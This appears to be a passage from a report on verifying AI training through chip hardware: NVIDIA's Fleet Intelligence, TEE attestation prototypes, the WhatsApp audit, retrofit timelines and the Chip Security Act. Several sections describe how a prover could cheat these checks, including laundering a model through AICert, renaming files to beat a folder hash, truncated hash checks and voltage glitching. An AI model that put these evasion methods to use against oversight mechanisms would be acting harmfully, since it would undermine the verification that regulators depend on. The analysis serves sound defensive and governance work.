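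Fleet Intelligence collects some data that would interest someone verifying training, such as how busy each GPU is and how well its links are working. However, NVIDIA describes signing only the integrity measurements, and the program that gathers the other data runs on a machine the owner controls, so a dishonest owner might be able to alter that data before sending it. Even accurate readings would show only that a GPU was busy, not which model it was training.

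On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI computing, to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, saw particular implications for NVIDIA's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, because new US rules on remote access to GPU servers also apply there.

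By then the software covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, about as many as a single very large cluster contains. By December 2026 NVIDIA was using attestation to help enforce a government's rules, but only for some customers and newer chips. It will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there.

### NVIDIA's case against built-in controls

NVIDIA developed this software while opposing any control that a chip's owner cannot remove. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that a built-in means of disabling GPUs would be a single point of failure, because anyone who learned to use it could shut down the hospitals, air-traffic systems and other services that rely on the chips. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a back door that let the government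 obtain keys to read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the back door undermined users' confidence.

NVIDIA also rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or erase remotely. It argues that those are optional software features under the user's control, whereas a hardwired switch would be a permanent flaw.

The CAIS Action Fund responds that location checks are not a kill switch. The bill states that nothing in it requires one, and software that responds to a ping can't disable the chip or read its data. The Clipper Chip, by contrast, was built partly to let officials read private messages. CNAS compares it with Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects the customer's own data, to argue that the design matters more than the category.

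This reply works for location checks and attestation, which only produce reports. It doesn't work for the operating license that CNAS proposed, because that license has no force unless it can stop a chip. NVIDIA's warning about a single point of failure applies directly to the license, since a stolen licensing key or a faulty update might halt many chips at once.

NVIDIA's distinction between voluntary software and imposed control is less firm than its post suggests. The mining limit was software that buyers could not turn off, although NVIDIA disclosed it before the sale. And foreign neoclouds will no longer be free to refuse Fleet Intelligence.

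Foreign buyers may distrust even a harmless mechanism. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over claims that its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, could track users or allow remote shutdown. NVIDIA denied the claims. CSIS warns that American chips with built-in enforcement features could lose customers to suppliers who seem more neutral. This distrust is a bigger problem for a treaty than for sales, because the Chinese government would have to agree to rely on NVIDIA's reports.

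## Prototypes that attest AI workloads on existing hardware

NVIDIA's fleet software can attest to a GPU's firmware, but not to the model the GPU is training. Since 2023, several groups have built systems that attest to the AI workload itself, using hardware already on sale. Most cover the testing or use of a finished model, and only a few cover training.

### A leased model with an off-switch

The November 2023 demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security dealt with the use of a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a scenario in which the owner of a valuable model leases it to a borrower, who runs it on their own machines. For example, the United States might lease a model to an ally.

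Mithril put the model in an SGX enclave on an Intel CPU. The enclave hides the weights from the borrower, reports how much computing the borrower does with the model, and lets the owner shut the model down. The owner can check an attestation before releasing the weights to make sure that the enclave contains the reporting and shutdown functions.

The institute said the system wasn't necessarily ready for deployment, because it ran on CPUs and some hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. The system also controls only the leased model, so the borrower can train or run anything else on the same machine.

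### AICert, from source code to certificate

The two organizations turned to training the next year. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, an open-source tool that ties a model's weights to the code and data used to produce them. It covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. By default it rents a virtual machine with one A100 GPU from Azure and uses a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip, run by the cloud provider. The sample job in the project's code repository, *AICert* (Mithril Security, 2023), fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 2,000 examples.

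That job produces a certificate as follows:

1. The developer builds an operating-system image from Mithril's published source code and uploads it to Azure. The build also generates the measurements to expect from that image.
2. The developer writes a settings file that names an exact version of the base model and of the dataset.
3. Azure starts the virtual machine. The TPM records the firmware in registers 0 to 3 and the operating system's kernel in register 4. Registers 12 and 13 must stay at zero, which shows that nobody has added start-up options or system extensions.
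4. AICert's server program hashes its own certificate into register 15. The developer's software checks the TPM's report before sending the settings.
5. The server downloads the base model and the data and hashes them into register 14.
6. Axolotl, an open-source training program, fine-tunes the model with no connection to the outside, so it can't fetch undeclared data.
7. The server hashes the finished weights into register 8, and the TPM signs the contents of all the registers.
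8. A verifier checks the signature and compares the software measurements with the expected values. AICert can't know in advance what registers 8, 14 and 15 should contain, so the verifier compares those with the declared files by hand.

If everything matches, the verifier can conclude:

*A virtual machine on Azure loaded the published AICert software, took in this base model and this dataset, and produced these weights.*

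That is far more than an H100's own report establishes, but it depends on trusting Azure. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* lists the cloud provider as a trusted party. This may be acceptable for a small company that rents its chips, but not for a company that trains in its own data centers, because the prover would then run the virtual TPM. The registers also don't cover the GPU's firmware. Aguirre and Millet planned to support Azure's confidential GPUs next.

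The certificate includes a figure for computing, which comes from the training software's own count, according to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*. The count leaves out the training of the base model, which can be nearly all of the total. TinyLlama's developers trained it on 3 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token:

- base model: 6 × 1.1 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10²² operations
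- one pass over 2,000 examples of 200 tokens each: 6 × 1.1 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

The certified part is less than a millionth of the whole. A prover could train a forbidden model elsewhere, submit it to AICert as a base model, and fine-tune it for a few steps. The verifier would see an unfamiliar hash but would not learn where the model came from.

Mithril Security explains that AICert shows which code ran on which data, and that somebody else has to inspect both. Aguirre and Millet therefore go too far when they write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors.

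Mithril says AICert does not slow training. This is plausible, because the hashing happens before and after the run and the GPU stays in ordinary mode. But Mithril warned against using AICert in production, and as of May 2025 the public code had not changed since June 2024.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Shavit's scheme needs a place where a verifier can test a prover's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried a small version of such a setup with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used an H100 in confidential mode and an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, both on Azure. The trial used GPT-2 in place of a secret Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret test.

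Trask and colleagues describe how a researcher wrote the test using made-up substitutes for the model and data. Both organizations then reviewed and signed the code. The two sides sent in their files over encrypted channels only after the hardware had attested to each layer of the system, from the firmware up to the application. This gave each side grounds to believe that only the agreed test had used its files.

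The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, and a real safety test would have far more code to review. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, went further by publishing a signed result that outsiders can check. Their prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE for cloud customers:

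1. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a fresh pair of encryption keys. Its attestation covers both the image and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer encrypts the model for that key, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave hashes what it receives, runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single score.
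4. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score, and publishes it in a log.
5. When someone later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log. It returns each answer with proof that the answer came from the tested model.

The last step stops a company from passing a test with one model and then selling another. But the log doesn't record how the company trained the model, and everyone has to trust Amazon, which makes and operates the hardware.

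Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four CPU cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| One L40S GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with a CPU that has no enclave. Most of the difference comes from using CPUs. The enclave cut speed by only 10%, though it doubled the price because it required a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Others have measured losses of a few percent for inference on H100s, which suggests that the overhead could be much lower still.

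### Systems that attest training

Verifiable Compute, a commercial product from EQTY Lab, is meant to cover training as well as inference. EQTY Lab calls it a "notary" that keeps a tamperproof record of all the code and data involved. According to Hedera, which runs a public ledger, the product uses the TEE on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and extends it to NVIDIA GPUs.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine first loads. The same keys sign a temporary key, which then signs any code or data that arrives later. A verifier could therefore learn what went into a run even if the developer added data after launch.

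An auditor would still have to go through these records to decide whether the run was allowed. The same paper suggests three ways to automate this. Developers could work through a programming interface that blocks forbidden jobs, software could scan the code and usage data, or a developer could make one narrow claim for the system to check. But a developer can avoid all of this by training with other software.

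*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) is closer to a true retrofit, because its GPUs need no security features. It enforces differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. For each batch, the GPU computes how every example would change the weights, cuts the largest changes down to a fixed limit, and adds them up. A program in the CPU's TEE repeats a random sample of this work to catch cheating. The program then adds random noise to the total and updates the weights, which it keeps inside the TEE. An auditor can use the attestation to check that this program controlled the training.

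The auditor learns that the training followed a rule, which a list of its inputs would not show. But the check is slow because the CPU has to repeat the GPU's work. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, a GPU was about 100 times as fast as four CPU cores. At that ratio, rechecking 1% of the work would take as long as the whole GPU job, and rechecking 0.1% would take about a tenth as long. A server with more cores would be faster, but training a frontier model would also require far more than one GPU.

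*AIBoMGen* (2026) avoids relying on the developer's account in another way. The developer trains the model on a shared platform, which observes the run as a neutral third party and signs a bill of materials for the model. The verifier has to trust whoever runs the platform, which a customer or a domestic regulator might do but a rival government probably would not.

### Private AI services and their public logs

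The largest deployments of workload attestation are commercial services that answer AI requests without letting the operator read them. The user's device is the verifier. Before sending any data, it checks which software the server has loaded, and it does not connect if the check fails.

A phone's owner can't tell from a hash whether a program is trustworthy, so the companies publish the hashes of their approved software in a log, and researchers can examine the programs on everyone's behalf. In June 2024, Apple promised such a log for Private Cloud Compute. It said it would publish the software images of "every production build" and that users' devices would send data only to servers that prove they run listed software (quoted in Willison 2024). Techstrong IT reports that researchers can download each release and start it in a simulated environment, but that Apple has published source code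 for only some components. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access that would let the company's engineers bypass the protections, even during an outage.

WhatsApp's service, which can summarize a user's unread messages, runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and H100 GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes what the measurements cover. The AMD processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. This initial file system checks the main file system against a hash it contains. The virtual machine then checks the GPU's attestation, and finally the hashes of the application and the model.

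Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log and signs each entry. The phone rejects any software without a valid signature, so Meta can't give one user a doctored version without leaving a record. But users have to trust Cloudflare that nobody has removed or altered old entries, because the log is a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that would let outsiders confirm this themselves.

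Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. An AI developer under a treaty would probably want the same arrangement. It works for WhatsApp because Meta is promising privacy, which depends mostly on the programs. A rule about a model's training or abilities would require someone to examine the parts that Meta withholds.

Tinfoil, a startup that also sells private AI, addresses the problem of settings that change after launch. According to Gloria Z, its measured start-up options commit the machine to one configuration file. At start-up, a small program runs first to enforce the file, collect attestations from the GPUs, and add the results to the report that the hardware signs.

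Gloria Z suggests that a company could let a treaty's auditor request attestations from all its servers, just as users do. The company could also require the attested program to log the computing used for each request.

### What the WhatsApp audit found

Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine its design before launch. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* that six consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks on the review, with full access to the source code. They found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity.

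Two of the eight came from settings outside the measurement. The virtual machine loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, after the hardware had taken its measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a Meta insider could have used one of these variables to load a malicious library, which could have copied every message while the attestation still passed. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and restricts what they can contain.

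The second gap was that the measurement left out the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so a hostile hypervisor could invent a device with permission to read and write the virtual machine's memory. Meta fixed this by including the tables' expected hash in the measurement and checking the tables against it at start-up.

Another problem was less serious here but would matter more in a check on training. Meta hashed a folder of private files by hashing each file's contents in alphabetical order, without including the names, so someone could rename the files, keep their order, and get the same hash. If a training certificate hashed its datasets this way, a prover could declare a prohibited file as unused and then rename it so that the program trained on it. Meta left the problem unfixed, arguing that the private files can't contain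 code that would run unmeasured.

The auditors also found that outsiders couldn't rebuild Meta's software from source and get the same hash. Hess and colleagues describe an attack this could hide, in which a developer swaps in a start-up program that checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The new program behaves normally in tests, and its own hash goes into the public log. A modern computer can then easily make the about 4 billion guesses the developer needs to find a malicious file that passes. Meta has since automated its builds and tightened its records of what goes into them, but in August 2025 the images were still not fully reproducible.

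At first, the servers that ran the language models didn't check the GPUs' attestation. The attestation reports also lacked a nonce from the user's phone, so an attacker who broke into a server once could have replayed its report indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly resolved four. The remaining eight were of low severity or informational.

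Trail of Bits concluded that these were flaws in how Meta had built and deployed the system, not in the idea of a TEE. That is a fair reading, but the team did not attempt physical attacks, and it had the cooperation of a company that wanted to find the flaws. A prover who intends to cheat would want to keep them, and a verifier would need similar access to the source code to find them.

### Which needs the prototypes meet

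The table shows how far each system could support the first two claims a verifier needs to establish. None of the systems establishes the third, completeness.

| System | Work covered | Accuracy: did the declared work run? | Compliance: did it obey a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leased-model demonstration | Use of one model | Yes, for that model | Yes, for the terms of the lease |
| AICert | Fine-tuning | Yes, if the verifier trusts the cloud provider | Only after separate inspection of code and data |
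| OpenMined's pilot | Testing | Yes, for the test | Could test a finished model |
| Attestable Audits | Testing and use | Yes, for the test and later answers | Yes, for rules about test scores |
| Verifiable Compute | Training and use | Yes, by the vendor's description | Through policy checks, by the vendor's description |
| *Towards TEE-Certified DP* | Training | Yes, with random rechecking | Yes, for a privacy rule |
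| *AIBoMGen* | Training | Yes, if the verifier trusts the platform | Only after separate inspection |
| WhatsApp's service | Use | Yes, for requests that users send | Yes, for privacy, if reviewers have examined the program |

Undeclared work could run on the same machine at the same time, since an attestation from one virtual machine can't show what the others are running. It could also run on the same GPU at another time. In OpenMined's pilot, the H100 ran an agreed program for about a minute, and the attestation didn't cover what the GPU did for the rest of the day. Requiring every GPU to attest continuously that it is running approved software would narrow this gap, but this wasn't tested in any of the prototypes.

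These systems cannot cover other chips. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, reviews methods that could help, including power and temperature sensors, tracking of chips from the factory onward, and inspections of suspected sites. The only on-chip method in the review that would cover hidden clusters is a tamper-proof chip that blocks forbidden work, and it would have to be a new product.

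## How long a retrofit was expected to take

To make every GPU attest continuously, or count its own operations in a way its owner can't falsify, someone has to add functions that the chips in today's data centers lack. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published estimates of how long this would take, ranging from three months to twelve years. The estimates differ so much mainly because they time different jobs:

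- writing new firmware for chips that customers already own, and getting them to install it
- putting new security hardware into the next chip design
- making that hardware withstand an owner who attacks it physically
- waiting for the new chips to replace the old ones

### The CNAS range

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of "involved technical effort" to secure the hardware, particularly against tampering. Several later estimates start from this range.

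By this estimate, firms that started work at publication would finish between July 2025 and January 2028. A firm that started in December 2026 would finish between June 2028 and December 2030.

CNAS's summary doesn't break its range of 18 months to four years down by task. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a table in the full report that gives separate times for a minimal and an ideal solution for each of the three kinds of owner. According to the essay, basic functions delivered as firmware would take months, and full tamper-proofing would take four to eight years. If that reading of the table is right, the summary's range is too short for a chip that must withstand a hostile state.

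The range also leaves out the time needed to persuade the firms, write the rules and replace old chips. The essay adds that CNAS gave no cost estimates and seemed to expect chip companies to lead the work, although outsiders have so far done most of the work on tamper evidence.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) attributes a longer estimate to CNAS, one that adds four years after the development work for "sufficiently widespread deployment." CNAS's summary does not contain that figure. It says only that developing and deploying the mechanisms would take months at best and most likely years. Four more years is still a reasonable allowance, because other researchers have separately estimated how long it would take to replace old chips and reached similar numbers.

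### A license delivered as firmware

The fastest proposal would use only the security features that a chip already has. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out how a firmware update could make a chip require an operating license:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license names this particular chip, has a higher number than any license used before, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature.
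3. If the license passes, the chip records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

The allowance is measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's sample license grants 10¹⁵ of them. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a realistic speed for an H100, the allowance would last about a week.

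Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. In the best case, the firmware could reach new and previously sold chips within a year. NVIDIA had already done something harder with its limit on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognize a type of work rather than just count, as a license does.

The chip needs to verify its firmware, block rollback and keep a record that its owner can't alter. Petrie concluded from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100 probably has all three, but could not tell how much protected memory was free. If the record didn't fit there, an owner could restore an old copy of it and reuse a license. Petrie suggested recording used licenses in the same kind of one-way fuses that block rollback. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of these to spare, and at one fuse per license, 100 fuses would allow less than two years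 of week-long licenses. Longer licenses would make the fuses last longer but give the regulator less control. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it.

Such a license, like any meter, would help a verifier check completeness but would not show which model a chip trained or what data it used.

Once the firmware is written, new chips could leave the factory with it, but someone would also have to persuade or compel the owners of older chips to install it. Petrie suggested making installation a condition of the warranty or of favorable treatment for future purchases. Those incentives wouldn't influence smugglers, who have no warranty. Shavit had already warned that some older chips might be impossible to retrofit and others impossible to find.

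The firmware would also be exposed to the chip's physical weaknesses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, written by Petrie and Onni Aarne in April 2025, describes a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage just as secure boot checks the signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the replacement firmware can pass the check.

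### Devices added to existing servers

A retrofit can also consist of new hardware fitted to an old server. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a system, called flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work obeys a set of rules, which the parties to an agreement could update later. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the chip from tampering. The designers were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early ones to compromise on security.

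*Technical Options* considers where to put the processor in a server already in use. The processor could be a card in a spare slot that reads the GPU's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks other devices from doing so. A data center therefore couldn't use this card and confidential mode together unless NVIDIA changed the mode. The processor could instead replace the network card, which handles all traffic between the GPU and other servers. Amazon already installs its own network cards in some NVIDIA systems, so the swap is possible in principle.

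Petrie and Aarne also estimated the labor involved:

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt existing methods to make a tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Analyze existing network cards and design the guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| Record what a group of chips computed, and check the record | About 24 |
| Decide automatically whether that work obeyed a rule | 4–14 or more |

The total is about 42 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. A team of 30 could do that in roughly one and a half to three years if the tasks divided evenly. Petrie and Aarne estimated the budget at $10 million to $100 million. They thought deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fitted modern servers easily. If not, deployment would have to wait until chipmakers built the system into new products.

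The last two projects make this estimate more relevant to training runs than the other estimates. They account for at least 28 person-years and address the problem Shavit left open, which is how to link a chip's records to a claim about training. Petrie's license avoids that problem, and the CNAS range is mainly about hardware security.

Two other works from 2025 gave similar estimates for added hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, states could verify rules on AI work in data centers "within a few years if serious efforts are made," partly by installing special-purpose monitoring hardware.

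According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024, less than half of the smallest budget that Petrie and Aarne later proposed. Developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. The essay, which counts its forecasts from early 2026, reports no active flexHEG projects and says progress appears to have stalled. It attributes this to weak incentives to adopt the technology and the high cost of developing something that may earn little.

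### Security built into the next chip

Chipmakers could make security hardware harder to remove by building it into the chip. Petrie proposed scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across a chip in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025). Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as directing data along one of two paths, and stops when its own license expires. A thief would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

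Each block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough once designers add protection against voltage attacks and against spies who infer secrets from a circuit's power use. Even if the blocks were several times larger, they would fill only a few percent of the chip.

Time is a bigger constraint than space on the chip. The design can't be added to a finished chip, and Petrie gives no date for it but says that hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture. NVIDIA doesn't publish its design schedules, but *Technical Options* cites reports that a major change takes about three years from design to release. It roughly estimates that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years.

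Physical hardening could add to the time a retrofit takes. Companies have sold tamper-resistant enclosures for small cryptographic devices for decades, and four products have the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. *Technical Options* notes that nobody has publicly broken these four, but it is unclear whether they would stop a state. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out far more heat and fit the servers that data centers use.

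The next table compares the main estimates. They aren't forecasts of what will happen, because each assumes that somebody decides to do the work.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time | Includes replacing old chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2024 | License delivered as firmware | Up to 1 year, at best | Not needed where owners install it |
| CNAS, 2024 | Hardware security developed by leading firms | 18 months to 4 years | No |
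| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* | Processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | Not needed |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* | New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years | Yes |
| *Technical Options* | Retrofitted flexHEG, if it fits easily | 2–4 years | Not needed |
| *Technical Options* | flexHEG built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years | Yes |
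| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* | Fully tamper-proof chips in major data centers | 6–12 years | Yes |

The two estimates for new chips from 2025 disagree most at the low end. *Technical Options* allows at least 2.7 years for replacement alone, which is longer than the other estimate's minimum of two years for design and replacement together. The two-year figure would require much faster replacement than past trends suggest, or a lower standard for when replacement is complete.

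### Old chips in a growing stock

The replacement time depends on how fast the world adds new chips. *Technical Options* uses an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips doubles every 10 months, or grows by a factor of about 2.3 (2¹²ᐟ¹⁰) each year.

Suppose that from some date every new chip has a certain feature, and that nobody retires an old one. If total computing power grows by a factor g each year, the share held by old chips after t years is

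share = 1 / gᵗ

With g = 2.3, old chips hold 1 / 2.3², or about 19%, after two years. Growth might slow, for example because of limits on electricity, so the table also shows the factor of 1.65 that *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* assumes.

| Years after the feature appears in all new chips | Old chips' share, growth of 2.3 | Old chips' share, growth of 1.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 61% |
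| 2 | 19% | 37% |
| 3 | 8% | 22% |
| 4 | 4% | 13% |

*Technical Options* allows 2.7 to 3.9 years for an old generation of chips to stop being useful for frontier development. At the faster growth rate, old chips would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and about 4% after 3.9 years. Adding the one to four years for design gives the report's overall range of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Old chips can still be a problem for a verifier when they make up a tiny fraction of the world's computing power, because they haven't become any slower. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 old H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, in about three days. Replacement would make it harder to use old chips for the largest runs, as Shavit expected, but it wouldn't enforce a fixed limit. To enforce one, a verifier would also have to find the old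 chips and then retrofit, monitor or destroy them.

Delay makes a retrofit harder because, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns, the pool of chips without governance features grows during development. If the pool's total computing power grew 2.3-fold a year from January 2024, it would reach about 3.5 times the starting amount after 18 months and 28 times after four years.

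### The 2026 readiness ratings

Ansari rates the readiness of 20 governance mechanisms on a four-level scale, based on a review of published research. "Currently deployable" means a working system or functional prototype exists, and "near-term" means the remaining work is engineering. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it.

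| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centers | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation built on commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| Checking a chip's location by software | Near-term |
| Attestation of AI workloads by TEEs | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D |
| flexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
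| Several parties jointly approving a training run by cryptography | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Evidence from hardware and prototypes fits this, since the features closest to use report a chip's identity or location, while those furthest from use deal with training.

Some of the ratings look too low. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more conservative one, and at least one of the sources was out of date. The paper says confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet support several GPUs at once, but NVIDIA supported eight H100s in one virtual machine by August 2025. Workload attestation also had working prototypes, such as AICert, well before 2026. Those prototypes aren't yet strong enough for governance, which is the standard Ansari's rating uses, but what they still lack is security and scale. flexHEG had an early prototype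 too.

### Deadlines in the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, set a legal deadline that could make chipmakers start work. The original Senate version of May 2025 gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification. A draft replacement text from July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended this to one year. According to CSIS, the government could also require further features, such as protection against tampering, within two years if it judged them appropriate.

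The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by a vote of 42 to 0 (Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new text, which keeps the one-year deadline but weakens the requirement. The Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as is practicable. The mechanism can be software, firmware or hardware, but periodic visits to the buyer's site also qualify. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for these visits unless inspectors came at random or on very short notice.

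The bill could therefore become law and take full effect without any change to a chip. Because it covers chips exported or transferred abroad, it also would not require a general retrofit of chips already in American data centers.

In the autumn of 2026, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported in October that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. In mid-November, negotiators were still deciding whether to include the Chip Security Act, and a final text was due in December. If the president signed the defense bill at the end of that month, the one-year deadline would fall at the end of December 2027, just before the CNAS range ends.

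Smuggling explains much of the support for the bill. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. There has been no comparable political pressure to verify training runs.

### What chipmakers had delivered by December 2026

By December 2026, NVIDIA had delivered several of the functions that only report on a chip, such as Fleet Intelligence's firmware attestation, but this did not cover the H100, the chip for which Petrie had hoped to deliver a license within a year. Fleet Intelligence also could not stop a chip, and NVIDIA opposed building in any way to do so. No product recorded weight snapshots as Shavit had proposed.

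NVIDIA's record suggests that even planned features take a long time. The H100's confidential mode took nearly 17 months to reach general release, and encrypted traffic between GPUs reached users about three years after NVIDIA first described it. NVIDIA wanted to sell both features, so the one-year estimate for adding a new function it did not want to chips that customers already had was optimistic.

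But the company can move quickly when it has a reason to. It took about three months to extend its mining limit from one graphics card to three more.

Lack of demand seems to explain more of the delay in location checks than technical difficulty does. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said the representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. His account is believable because NVIDIA had by then built its own location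 software.

Operating licenses are a fairly simple method, but chipmakers have little reason to sell a product that a government can switch off. Petrie suggests offering them access to restricted markets in return, which would require a change in export policy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more generally that adoption by chipmakers limits hardware governance more than technical feasibility does.

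That argument is less convincing for checks on training. More money might well have produced a tamper-evident enclosure by 2026, since the published estimates of development time are short and the known methods are old, but money alone might not have produced a chip that can withstand attacks by a state's laboratories or a transcript check that a determined prover can't fool. CNAS's range did not include the transcript check, and Petrie and Aarne, who budgeted for checking workloads, said such checks needed significant research before anyone could deploy them.
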